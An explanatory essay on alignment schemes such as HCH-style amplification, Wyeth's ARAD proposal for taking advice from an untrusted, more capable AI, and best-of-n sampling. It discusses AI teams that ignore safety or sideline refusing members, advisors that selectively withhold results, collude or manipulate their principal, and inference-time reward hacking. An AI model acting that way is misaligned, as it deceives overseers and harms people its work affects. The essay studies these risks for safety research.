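Repeated review stops improving the drafts after a few rounds. If one draft in ten contains the wrong decision, and each round of review corrects half of the wrong drafts but spoils one in fifty of the right ones, then 6.8% are wrong after the first round. The share never falls below about 3.8%, because at that point each round spoils as many drafts as it corrects.

Having the copy revise its own drafts stays close to what the original does anyway. If the record includes the clerk's deletions and second drafts, imitation training has already taught the copy how she revises. But nobody told her to keep looking for faults. If she ends a letter by asking after the customer's dog, a copy told to look for problems might mark the question as irrelevant. After five rounds, the letter might have no errors but no longer sound like hers.

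### Capability amplification and HCH

In 2016, Christiano proposed *capability amplification*, a much more general way of getting better answers from the same policy. It uses one policy, $A$, to carry out a better policy, $A^+$, usually by running $A$ many times. By "better" he meant that people would be at least as happy with $A^+$ as with $A$ in any situation they thought might arise. Running $A^+$ normally takes far more computation than running $A$.

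In his example, someone has twenty seconds to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and can question a system that has the relevant facts but can't combine them. The person asks how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and then how much sugar does. The system answers 360 grams for salt and two kilograms for sugar, so the person can report that sugar is about six times more soluble.

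Christiano also imagined a machine that answers each question exactly as a person would if she had the machine too. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. He calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". At the time he thought it was the best precise definition anyone had of a person's enlightened judgement, though it had plenty of problems. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers questions with the help of a model $M$. HCH is the model that this operation leaves unchanged:

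$$\mathrm{Amp}(\mathrm{HCH}) = \mathrm{HCH}$$

Training a model to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ over and over would reach HCH only with unlimited data, model size and training time. But an owner who already has a faithful copy can run a finite version without any further training:

```
ANSWER(question, levels)
  1. Start a fresh copy and show it the question.
  2. Let it work for 15 minutes, not counting time spent waiting.
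     If levels > 0, it may ask up to ten sub-questions.
  3. For each sub-question q, run ANSWER(q, levels - 1)
     and show the copy the result.
  4. Return the copy's final answer and shut the copy down.
```

Imagine that a faulty seal may have damaged thousands of washing machines, and the company asks the clerk's copy what to offer the owners. The first copy might ask which models have the seal, what the law requires in each country and what the company has already told customers. The copy that gets the legal question asks ten narrower ones, and so on through four levels below the first. The number of copies is

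$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}111$$

At 15 minutes each, they work about 2,778 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If every copy asks its ten questions at once, the longest chain contains five copies, so the answer takes at most 75 subjective minutes, or 45 seconds at 100 times human speed. But if each question depends on the answer to the one before, only one copy can work at a time, and the same tree takes nearly 28 hours at that speed.

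A single copy could also spend 2,778 hours on the problem alone, but the owner would have to trust it over a very long run. Ten years of the clerk's record contain tens of thousands of 15-minute stretches of work and very few projects that lasted a year, so the owner can check the copy's short runs much more thoroughly than its long ones. Every copy in the tree also starts from the same tested state and runs only briefly, so none has time to drift far.

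### How errors travel up the tree

If each copy makes a mistake of its own 1% of the time, about 111 of the 11,111 answers contain one. Whether the final answer suffers depends on how often a wrong answer misleads the copy that asked for it. Call this probability $s$, and let $p_{k-1}$ be the error rate one level down. If errors are independent, the error rate at the next level up is

$$p_k = 1 - 0.99\,(1 - s\,p_{k-1})^{10}$$

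The first copy's answer is wrong about 2% of the time when $s = 0.05$ and about 25% of the time when $s = 0.2$. Each copy has ten chances to be misled, so errors accumulate rapidly from level to level once $s$ is above about 0.1. A tree can therefore tolerate many wrong answers if its copies are good at noticing them.

The owner can also put every question to three copies and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability

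$$3\,(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

This leaves about 3 mistakes instead of 111, for three times the work.

However, the copies have the same weights and read the same question, so they share blind spots. Voting removes mistakes that come from chance, such as a run starting its answer with an unlikely word, but not mistakes that come from the clerk's beliefs. If she thinks a guarantee runs from the date of purchase when it runs from delivery, every faithful copy will think so too. If half of the 1% error rate comes from beliefs like this, about 56 wrong answers remain whether there are three votes or three hundred. A unanimous vote may also make the owner more confident in those answers.

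The owner could vary the wording of the question, give each copy different documents, or tell one copy to argue the opposite case. This makes the copies' errors less alike but also puts the copies in less familiar situations. Adding copies of other people would probably help more, though the result would be a committee's judgement instead of the imitated person's.

Even when there is no right answer, voting changes how the copy behaves. If the clerk approves nine in ten requests of a certain kind, a majority of three copies approves about 97% of them, and a majority of 101 approves almost all. If she makes a generous exception in four cases out of ten, a majority of 101 makes one in only about 2% of cases. Voting among many copies turns her tendencies into fixed rules, which helps prevent rare lapses such as sending a file to a stranger but also removes kindnesses she shows only sometimes.

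### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky's main objection to amplification is that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned. He compares such a system to one in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. The person inside can't make the system order the food they like, because they don't know what any of the symbols mean. Yudkowsky argues that good people operating the parts of a computer likewise can't make its program good if none of them sees what the program is doing.

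Yudkowsky's example is a group of copies that each run for at most a day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day, but none runs long enough to learn calculus. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Yudkowsky thinks that if they succeed, they must be carrying out the steps of a larger procedure that none of them understands. They could not tell whether that procedure was using the method for good or evil, so their good intentions could not guide it. He also warns that a group clever enough to search for answers its members approve of would probably find ways to manipulate those members.

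Christiano replied that he was not assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks systems become misaligned because of particular optimisation pressures inside them. He would therefore start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that this would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

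This reply answers the general objection, but much still depends on how the agents are combined. One advantage of the washing-machine tree is that an investigator can follow any branch, because the copies exchange questions and answers in plain English. But at five minutes per answer, reading the whole tree would take about 926 hours.

Yudkowsky's example also depends on the one-day limit. He granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty and could do nice things. But he understood that Christiano's plan could only use people working for a day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. A faithful copy that could safely run for months would escape this limit if it could learn calculus in that time. If Byrnes is right about linear algebra, though, a copy with fixed weights might never learn calculus.

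A tree can also go wrong on subjects that its members understand. One critic imagines a copy near the bottom that ignores its question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and adds a persuasive argument. The copy above is convinced and passes the argument on. In a very large tree this happens many times, and the messages that reach the top are the ones copies are most inclined to repeat, whether or not they are true. Hubinger hopes to ensure that all the optimisation in HCH comes from the humans rather than from this kind of selection. Copies of one person may be especially vulnerable to it, since an argument that fools one of them will probably fool the rest.

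The critic based much of his case on how badly large organisations solve problems. Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, replied that economists attribute most of these failures to people's differing interests, which copies of one person would mostly not have. The critic answered that he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people broadly wanted the same thing and still had many coordination problems. But he expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone.

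### Tasks that resist division

Christiano thought the most interesting obstacle was a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand. He imagined asking for a very good textbook on general relativity from copies that each last one day and have never encountered calculus. Perhaps no series of messages could make one of them understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, but individual copies would still have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly.

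He calls such a barrier an *obstruction*. It divides all policies into a lower and a higher group, and amplification can never make a policy in the lower group as good as those in the higher. In his simplest case, a person hears a series of ones and zeros, one per second, and then gives an answer that nobody can work out except by asking that person. If the procedure must finish within one day, it can never find the person's answer to a series that takes two days to hear, no matter how many copies it runs. Some of what the clerk knows could be like this. She might need months of dealing with a supplier to find out whether she trusts it, and thousands of copies that each read one email would not have the same experience.

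An engineer who had worked on many design teams said that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, which is very hard to notice unless one person knows about both. He was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. Hubinger mentions that trees of humans might also be unable to reproduce intuitive flashes of insight.

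Letters can also be hard to divide. A customer might mention her late husband once, in the middle of a paragraph about delivery dates. A copy that reads the whole letter will probably notice and take it into account in its answer. If several copies each extract the facts from one part of the letter, the copy writing the reply may learn only that she wants a new delivery date.

### Trials with people and early models

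The research organisation Ought studied the hypothesis behind these proposals, that people can solve complex intellectual problems by repeatedly dividing them into small parts that make sense on their own. Ought called this *factored cognition*. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 trial in which volunteers passed programming puzzles along a chain. Each player had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for someone who had not seen the puzzle. Each puzzle would have taken one player between 20 and 90 minutes alone.

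The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which was hard to find in ten minutes. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried. They made the most progress when someone had left a separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans did not compare the two methods rigorously, and practice might have helped, so they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient this way.

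Members of a tree also have to judge arguments without seeing all the evidence. Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. One expert read a review, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be right. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

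Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the results, and other choices gave accuracies as low as 55%. Judges often disagreed about the same step.

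Dividing up the text directly caused some of the failures. In one case, quotations describing the characters as kids and brats supported the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The rest of the review suggested they were older, but no short quotation showed this. In another review, a paragraph about a woman's series of miserable encounters gave a good impression of the film, although no single sentence praised it.

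In 2021, researchers at OpenAI applied a similar method to whole books. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they were as good as summaries written by people. But they often left out important details or missed the broader context.

### Models that call themselves

In newer systems, the model determines how to divide a task. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a program that stores a long prompt as a variable instead of giving it to the model directly. The model writes code to search the text, cut out passages and start new runs of itself on them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a version in which each sub-question opens a separate working space called a frame. The model is given only the current frame, and when that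 frame is finished, only its answer goes back to the frame that opened it. This closely resembles the tree of clerks, but uses a general model instead of a copied person.

In the 2025 experiments, models scored nearly 100% on finding a single hidden fact in a long text, with or without recursion. Recursion significantly improved their results on OOLONG, a much more complex test. The original system used only one level of recursion by default. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this work with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Deeper recursion apparently made these models start redundant runs, lose the required format and use enormous amounts of time and text.

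*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) also uses only one level, with the same model at the top and below. For the clerk, one level with ten questions would mean 11 copies and less than three hours of work. That would help with a long file, but it is far fewer than the 11,111 copies in the washing-machine example.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

The best evidence on whether agents still behave well when they divide up a task comes from teams built from a single model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten were requests to a consultancy for a business plan, based on cases where US regulators had taken action against real companies. The other two were software projects. Another model scored the plans for business value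 and for how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

The teams' plans were more effective than those of single agents but followed the principles less well. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which plans came from teams also found a gap.

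The single agents in the consultancy tasks had the same list of roles as the team, and instructions to imagine a discussion between its members before writing. A single run of the model therefore behaved better when it imagined the discussion than several runs did when they actually held one. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued. A tree of clerks could have the same fault, because if one copy in ten objects to a plan, the copy above still has nine useful answers and may go ahead with those.

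Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated the causes in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

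When Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked as a team of one manager and eight programmers, the share of sepsis cases its programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked as a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, so a team's behaviour is hard to predict from how capable or well behaved the model is when it works alone.

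Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. This is simpler than the failure Yudkowsky described, in which agents carry out an algorithm beyond their understanding. Here a single agent could write the whole program, but agents in teams mostly kept to the parts they had been given.

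Neither group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably solved the problem, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to write down the system's safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program. In a tree of clerks, the owner could attach the original question and a page of the clerk's priorities to every sub-question, and let one copy reject the finished plan. But every copy would then spend some of its 15 minutes on the wider context instead of its own question.

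These results are a warning about dividing work, but they don't show that a team of faithful copies would behave badly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews on groups of aligned agents established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. It also cites work in which changing the order of the agents substantially altered the group's decisions, with the same models and prompts. In the studies by Shen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues, the tasks deliberately set business goals against safety, and the agents were given jobs, such as project manager, that may have influenced their behaviour. These studies compared each team with a single agent, so they can't show whether a team of copies would decide as one particular person would.

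For small trees, the clerk could help test this herself. A tree with two levels below the first has 111 copies and does about 28 hours of work, which would take her less than four days. She and the tree could each decide the same few difficult complaints, and she could read the tree's reasons and say which decisions she would stand by. With three levels, one complaint would take her about seven weeks. With four, it would take her well over a year, and by the end she might not judge the case as she would have at the start.

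## Taking advice from a more capable system

Every copy in a tree of clerks has the same abilities as the clerk, so if one copy can't find a proof or an idea, all 11,111 together may not find it either. A more capable AI might supply it. But nobody has shown that such an AI is trustworthy, and if the clerk simply followed its recommendations, her good character would no longer protect anyone. Wyeth has proposed a way to use such an AI's help without having to trust it.

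He calls his proposal Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD). "Adversarially robust" means the help should be safe to use even if its source is hostile. The *principal* is the trusted party who makes the decisions, and the *advisor* is the more capable, untrusted system that offers help.

### How the scheme works

1. Someone whose values other people endorse takes the role of principal.
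2. Developers build an advisor slightly more capable than the principal, and train it to give advice that the principal can use safely.
3. The principal consults the advisor under strict rules about what to ask and which answers to act on.
4. A program records what the principal does with the advisor's help.
5. Developers train a copy on that record by imitation learning. The copy can then become the principal for a more capable advisor.

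The rules are the central part of the plan. Wyeth wants a mathematical guarantee that, under these rules, the advice a principal chooses to use can't harm her on average.

ARAD gets its extra ability from the advisor, whereas amplification gets it by combining many runs of a system that people already trust. Byrnes described the advisor as the product of a general training method that could produce arbitrarily smart AIs, but that developers would push only a little further each time. Wyeth agreed, and added that it is also important to train the advisor through its dealings with the principal. He borrowed a good deal from HCH, but he considers such schemes highly unstable and hopes that rules about advice can stabilise them.

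His intuition is that he could take advice from someone as clever as himself who thinks 1.5 times faster without being badly misled. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, and he could ignore whatever he couldn't check. He claims only that a wise enough principal can safely consult a slightly more capable advisor.

Building an advisor only slightly more capable than a person may be difficult, because language models are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Wyeth suggests that an early advisor could be a human with access to a language model. He worries more about an advisor that turns out far too capable, and would test its abilities rigorously. Byrnes points out that such tests would not measure what an advisor learns later. For example, nobody can know how good it will be at computer security until it has studied the subject for a long time.

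The last step of the scheme can fail if the record leaves out the advisor's answers. Suppose the clerk installs a program only when the advisor has proved it safe, which happens half the time. If the copy can't tell which programs would pass, its lowest-loss prediction is that she installs each one with probability 0.5. Acting on that prediction, it would install programs that nobody had proved safe, which she never did. So the copy must either keep an advisor or learn by imitation to do the advisor's work, which takes abilities the clerk never had.

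### Two gambles

Wyeth uses two small decision problems to show when a principal should act on advice. In one, she chooses between a sure $6 and a gamble that draws one of ten numbers at random and pays $10 if that number wins. Each number is $f(x)$ for some hidden $x$, where $f$ is a *one-way function*, meaning it is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A number wins if the third digit of its $x$ is 1, so she would have to reverse $f$ to find out whether it wins.

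In Wyeth's figures, that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She can't find any of the hidden values, so as far as she can tell, each number has an even chance of winning. The gamble is worth $5 on average, so she should take the $6.

Now an advisor gives her the hidden values for seven of the numbers. She can check each value by computing $f(x)$ and comparing the result with the list. All seven win. Even if the other three lose, she has a 70% chance of $10, so the gamble is worth at least $7 and she should accept it.

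If the advisor shows her only five winners, she might treat the other five numbers as coin tosses and value the gamble at

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 7.50$$

But an advisor that can reverse the function five times may have reversed it ten times and left out the losing results. In that case the gamble is worth only $5, and she should take the sure payment.

A principal who always treated undisclosed numbers as coin tosses would accept the gamble after seeing three winners, because she would then value it at $6.50. A hostile advisor that knew the whole list could show her three winners whenever the list contained three, four or five, and otherwise say nothing. Over many random lists she would average about $4.99, a dollar less than if she had ignored the advisor. If she insists on seeing seven winners before accepting, no advisor can bring her average below $6, and one that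 always shows her every winner raises it to about $6.24.

In Wyeth's other gamble, the last five numbers come from a different function. Under some cryptographic assumptions, the principal can show that the advisor can't reverse this function. The advisor shows her that the first five numbers all win. It doesn't know whether the last five win, so it can't be hiding that they lose. She can safely treat them as coin tosses, and the gamble really is worth $7.50.

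In both gambles, a win she has checked counts as $1 toward the average payout, a number the advisor can't check counts as 50 cents, and a number the advisor might have checked but didn't show her counts as nothing.

| Wins shown | Others the advisor might know | Others beyond its power | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | $7.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | $5.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | $7.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | $6.50 |

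The hard numbers are less useful if the advisor supplied them, because it could have started with a losing $x$ and computed $f(x)$, and would then know the losers without reversing anything. Some one-way functions also reveal individual digits of $x$ even though the whole of $x$ is hard to recover, so a careful version of the gamble would use a digit that is provably hard to guess.

### Pessimism about facts an adversary could have selected

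Wyeth calls the general strategy *cryptographic pessimism*. The principal assumes the worst about any fact that the advisor might have known when it decided what to tell her. For facts it couldn't have known, she uses ordinary probabilities. One way to write this is that she chooses the action $a$ that achieves

$$\max_a \; \min_{s \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[U(a, s, u)\big]$$

where $s$ stands for the facts within the advisor's reach, $u$ for those beyond it, and $U$ for how well things turn out by her own standards. The set $S$ contains every possibility that fits what she has checked. People reason in much the same way when a house for sale has photographs of every room except the kitchen.

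A Bayesian, who assigns a probability to everything uncertain, could also be suspicious of the missing numbers, but she would need to estimate the probability $q$ that the advisor is hiding losers. The gamble with five wins and no hard numbers is then worth $7.50 - 2.50q$ dollars, and she should accept it when $q$ is below 0.6. It is hard to see how she could tell 0.5 from 0.7 for a system more capable than she is. The pessimistic rule doesn't need this estimate, but it costs her $1.50 whenever the advisor was honest and could reverse only those five numbers.

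Wyeth would like a Bayesian theory that recommends pessimism exactly when it is appropriate. He is unsure whether Bayesian consistency is the right goal for someone who hasn't worked out everything that follows from what they know. He suspects that infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent prepares for the worst across a set of probability distributions, contains a similar idea.

### Advice that a machine can check

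Wyeth's safest form of advice is a formal proof. The principal writes a mathematical statement in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. The advisor tries to prove the statement, and a program checks the proof. In the strictest version, which *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* describes, the program then discards the proof and outputs a single bit, so the principal learns only whether the advisor produced a valid proof.

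*Provably safe systems* (2023) explains that this arrangement is appealing because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and because checking a proof takes little compute. The principal therefore doesn't have to judge the advisor's motives. The advisor can't choose the subject or add an argument of its own, so it can only produce a valid proof or fail to produce one.

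The principal learns very little when the advisor fails to produce a proof. The statement may be false, the proof may be too difficult, or the advisor may be holding it back. Suppose the company is considering 20 programs for paying refunds, and the clerk asks for a proof that each one never pays for the same order twice. If she installs whichever program gets a proof, the advisor can choose any program that meets this condition, including one with some other fault. It would be safer to pick a program on other grounds, ask about that one, and decide beforehand what to do if no proof comes. Wyeth says this is why the rules must specify a carefully chosen sequence of statements.

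The advisor's influence can also add up. Over 100 questions, the advisor can choose among up to about $10^{30}$ patterns of success and failure (100 bits). Wyeth thinks it would have to be far smarter than people to do harm with so few bits, if it could at all.

An advisor that chose which statements to prove would have far more influence. One commenter imagined humans who can send only valid proofs to a hostile alien civilisation whose mathematics is a thousand years behind theirs, and asked which proofs they would send to make it collapse. Another participant replied that those humans could choose what to prove, whereas the advisor can't, and that the principal never sees the advisor's proofs. The first commenter agreed that this makes a huge difference.

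Even a valid proof may not establish what the principal wanted to know. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture on turning ordinary mathematics into formal statements, warns that "provable is not faithful". If the clerk wants a program that never sends a customer's file to a stranger, but the formal statement mentions only email, a program that uploads files to a public website could still satisfy the statement. The lecture describes a check in which someone translates the formal statement back into ordinary language. The principal can then compare the translation with what she meant, though she shouldn't rely on the advisor to produce it.

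*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* extends the one-bit method to all problems in the class NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, the company might ask whether its vans can deliver 300 replacement seals in a day, and the certificate would be a set of workable routes. If the checker discards the certificate, the company learns only that suitable routes exist. Passing the routes on would be more useful, but it would also let the advisor choose among all the routes that meet the company's conditions.

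Checked proofs don't provide most of what people want from an advisor. The clerk can't learn from a theorem whether a grieving customer would prefer a phone call, or whether a supplier will keep its promises. An advisor that only proves statements on request also doesn't contribute new ideas, because the principal has to think of each statement herself. This could severely limit its use for AI alignment research, since finding the right theorem is often harder than proving it. Wyeth himself doesn't expect a wise principal to accept a complete alignment plan that an advisor has invented.

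### Letting more advice through

Wyeth would start with checked proofs and cautiously allow other kinds of advice. One early use would be to improve the checking system. If the principal already trusts a slow checker, an advisor could prove that a faster one is secure. Later the principal might accept *heuristic arguments*, which make a conclusion likely without proving it, or advice on how to reason better.

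A weaker advisor can't prepare the principal for a stronger one just by proving that some kind of advice is safe, because the stronger advisor could supply the same proof and then give the advice. Wyeth therefore wants to use the weaker advisor's limits to do things that would be unsafe with the stronger one, as in the gamble with the hard function.

Another approach to checking untrusted advice is *debate*, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Wyeth thinks it would be insane to let a human read a debate between superintelligences, and his rules don't require one. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, studies how to check a single untrusted system when its work draws on human judgement or an outside database such as the web. It finds methods that work if either the final result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the outside answers were wrong, or the outside source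 behaves like a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of mathematical function.

Spot checks are more useful when the conclusion doesn't depend on just a few answers. Suppose an advisor reads 100,000 letters and reports that 40% mention a leak. After it has committed to a classification for every letter, the clerk rereads 300 at random. If the advisor misclassified 1% of the letters, she has a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If it misclassified only one letter, she will almost certainly miss it, but one letter hardly affects the 40%. The same check would be nearly useless if she had asked whether any customer had been injured, because the answer could depend on a single letter.

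### Objections to the plan

One reader doubted that any mathematical guarantee could rule out harm, because what counts as harm depends on the whole of human values. They suggested that even the shortest description of those values might be as long as the human genome, which is nearly a gigabyte. Wyeth replied that the proof only has to show that the rules protect a principal by her own standards, whatever they are, so it doesn't need to describe anyone's values. This is true of his gambles, since the case for insisting on seven winners doesn't depend on what she would do with the money.

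This is a good reply when the principal knows what is at stake in a decision. She knows what a winning number pays, but she may not know how a business plan would affect people she hasn't thought about. Another reader argued that proving real-world advice harmless would take a perfect model of the world. Wyeth wants to find out which kinds of advice reliably help people pursue their goals, and would accept statistical guarantees or strong heuristic arguments instead of such a proof. He admits that the vast majority of the mathematics, including the design of the rules, still needs to be done.

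If the guarantee holds for any values, it also holds for a dictator's. The reader who brought up the genome pointed out that Stalin and Pol Pot were human too. He proposed a hierarchy of principals, in which society could overrule a company and the company could overrule a user. Wyeth answered that people have got along reasonably well so far, and that the rules can include such restrictions. He would also augment many people at once, so that no small group became too powerful.

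ARAD demands a lot from each principal. Wyeth's ideal principal is a good person who is also extremely careful and fully understands the mathematics behind the rules. Few people fit that description, and many people whom others would trust with a refund or a secret don't. Another reader recommended a committee, arguing that deceiving a thousand people is harder than deceiving one. Wyeth allows for committees but expects them to be somewhat harder to use.

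Wyeth warned that the advisors might make deals with one another to manipulate the principal. Byrnes thought this understated the danger, because advisors with the same misaligned goal would cooperate without a deal. Wyeth considers a shared goal very unlikely, since each advisor would come from a separate training run. He still accepts a risk, and says the principal should not let an advisor design the next set of rules on its own. He also expects that no reasonable version of the plan would let advisors message each other directly.

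Training advisors separately offers only limited reassurance, because the same fault could appear in all of them if developers use similar data and reward the same kind of helpfulness each time. A shared fault matters more for advice that the principal has to judge for herself than for checked proofs, which are valid whatever the advisor's goal.

The plan could also put developers at a disadvantage, because they would have to hold back a training method that might produce a much more capable system in one step. Byrnes expects this alignment tax to be quite high. Wyeth agrees that it would be pretty high, but lower than the tax of competing with deep learning using a home-made alternative, and he doesn't think it is the plan's weak point. Much depends on how strict the rules are. The commenter who imagined the alien civilisation doubts that a society unwilling to pause AI development would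 accept a system that discards every proof. The participant who suggested this system calls it deliberately extreme, and thinks a politically acceptable compromise probably exists.

### Wyeth's own doubts

Wyeth estimates that the plan has about a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone does everything right. The copy might be unfaithful, lose its sanity in isolated and unnatural conditions, or read advice that corrupts it. He thinks such a failure would be reasonably likely to happen while the system was still close to human level, when people might be able to recover. He offers no calculation for the 25%, but it is a high estimate from the plan's own inventor. Despite proposing the plan, he thinks it would be better not to build human-level AI anytime soon.

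He later added a note that he now doubts ARAD is workable as it stands, because nobody knows how to put a reasonable limit on what a language model has computed. Suppose reversing a function takes a year on the advisor's hardware, and the principal allows it one hour to answer. A simple program that starts from nothing couldn't reverse the function in that time. But a language model has already used an enormous amount of computation in training, which the one-hour limit doesn't restrict, and its weights may store useful results.

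In *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth compares a trained language model to a *circuit*, a fixed network of operations for inputs of a certain size. In principle, every yes-or-no problem on inputs of one size has a circuit that solves it, because a circuit can contain a table of all the answers. To show that the advisor could not find a fact, the principal would need a *lower bound*, a proof that no circuit below a given size could find it. Wyeth writes that a theory of such bounds basically doesn't exist. Some compact circuits might work for reasons that mathematicians won't understand for hundreds of years. He thinks ARAD would also need a well-developed theory of how training prepares a model to learn while in use, and he knows of none.

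Without a limit on the advisor, the principal can no longer treat the five hard numbers as coin tosses. She has to assume the advisor might know they are losers, so the cautious value of the gamble falls from $7.50 to $5. Choosing the function and the numbers at random after training would make a stored table much less useful, though the model might still have learned a fast way to reverse functions of that type. But principals can't choose the facts they need advice about at random. A model might have learned years earlier, in training, that a supplier was dishonest or that a design had a flaw.

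This problem doesn't affect checked proofs, because their validity doesn't depend on how much the advisor has computed. Wyeth still thinks ARAD may help theorists by giving them an easier version of the alignment problem to work on. But checked proofs might make the employer's refund software safer without making the copy of the clerk any better at answering letters.

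## Training for better results while staying close to the original

A more direct way to improve the copy's letters is to score each one and favour those that score well. The score might be a customer's rating, or it might come from a *reward model*, a network that developers train to predict such ratings. The imitative model this process starts from is called the *base policy*. Favouring high scores can produce better letters than the clerk usually writes, but no score covers everything she cares about. The owner therefore needs to limit how far the copy moves from the base policy, and to choose that limit carefully.

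### Choosing the best of several drafts

In *best-of-n sampling*, the copy independently writes $n$ drafts of the same letter, the reward model scores them, and a program sends the highest-scoring one. The copy's weights stay the same, and it still writes every draft by imitation, but selection changes how often each kind of letter is sent. Suppose the clerk approves nine in ten requests of a certain kind, and the company's reward model scores refusals above approvals. With one draft, the copy refuses 10% of the time. With ten drafts it refuses 65% of the time, and with 100 it almost always refuses. Each refusal might sound exactly like her, although she would have approved most of those requests.

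If $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\pi_n$ is the policy that results from choosing the best of $n$ drafts, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 100$ this is about 3.6 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same thing twice, as when it writes a whole letter.

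Even a small divergence can allow a large change in behavior, such as going from 10% refusals to 100%, which is a divergence of only 2.3 nats. Choosing the best of $n$ drafts sets a more concrete limit. The program can only send a letter that the copy drafted, so no letter can become more than $n$ times as likely. If the copy would leak a customer's file once in 10,000 letters, choosing the best of 100 drafts could raise this to at most about once in 100.

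More drafts also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose one draft in 50 promises the customer something the company can't deliver. The reward model gives these drafts a perfect score of 1, but their true quality is 0. The other drafts are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them correctly.

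| Drafts | Average score of the chosen letter | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.13 |

The reward model's score keeps rising with more drafts, but true quality peaks at seven drafts and then collapses. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and a range of similar methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This makes it easy for their algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best number of drafts from a sample with both the reward model's scores and true ones. For a copy of the clerk, she would have to provide the true scores, and the owner would need new ones whenever the letters changed much.

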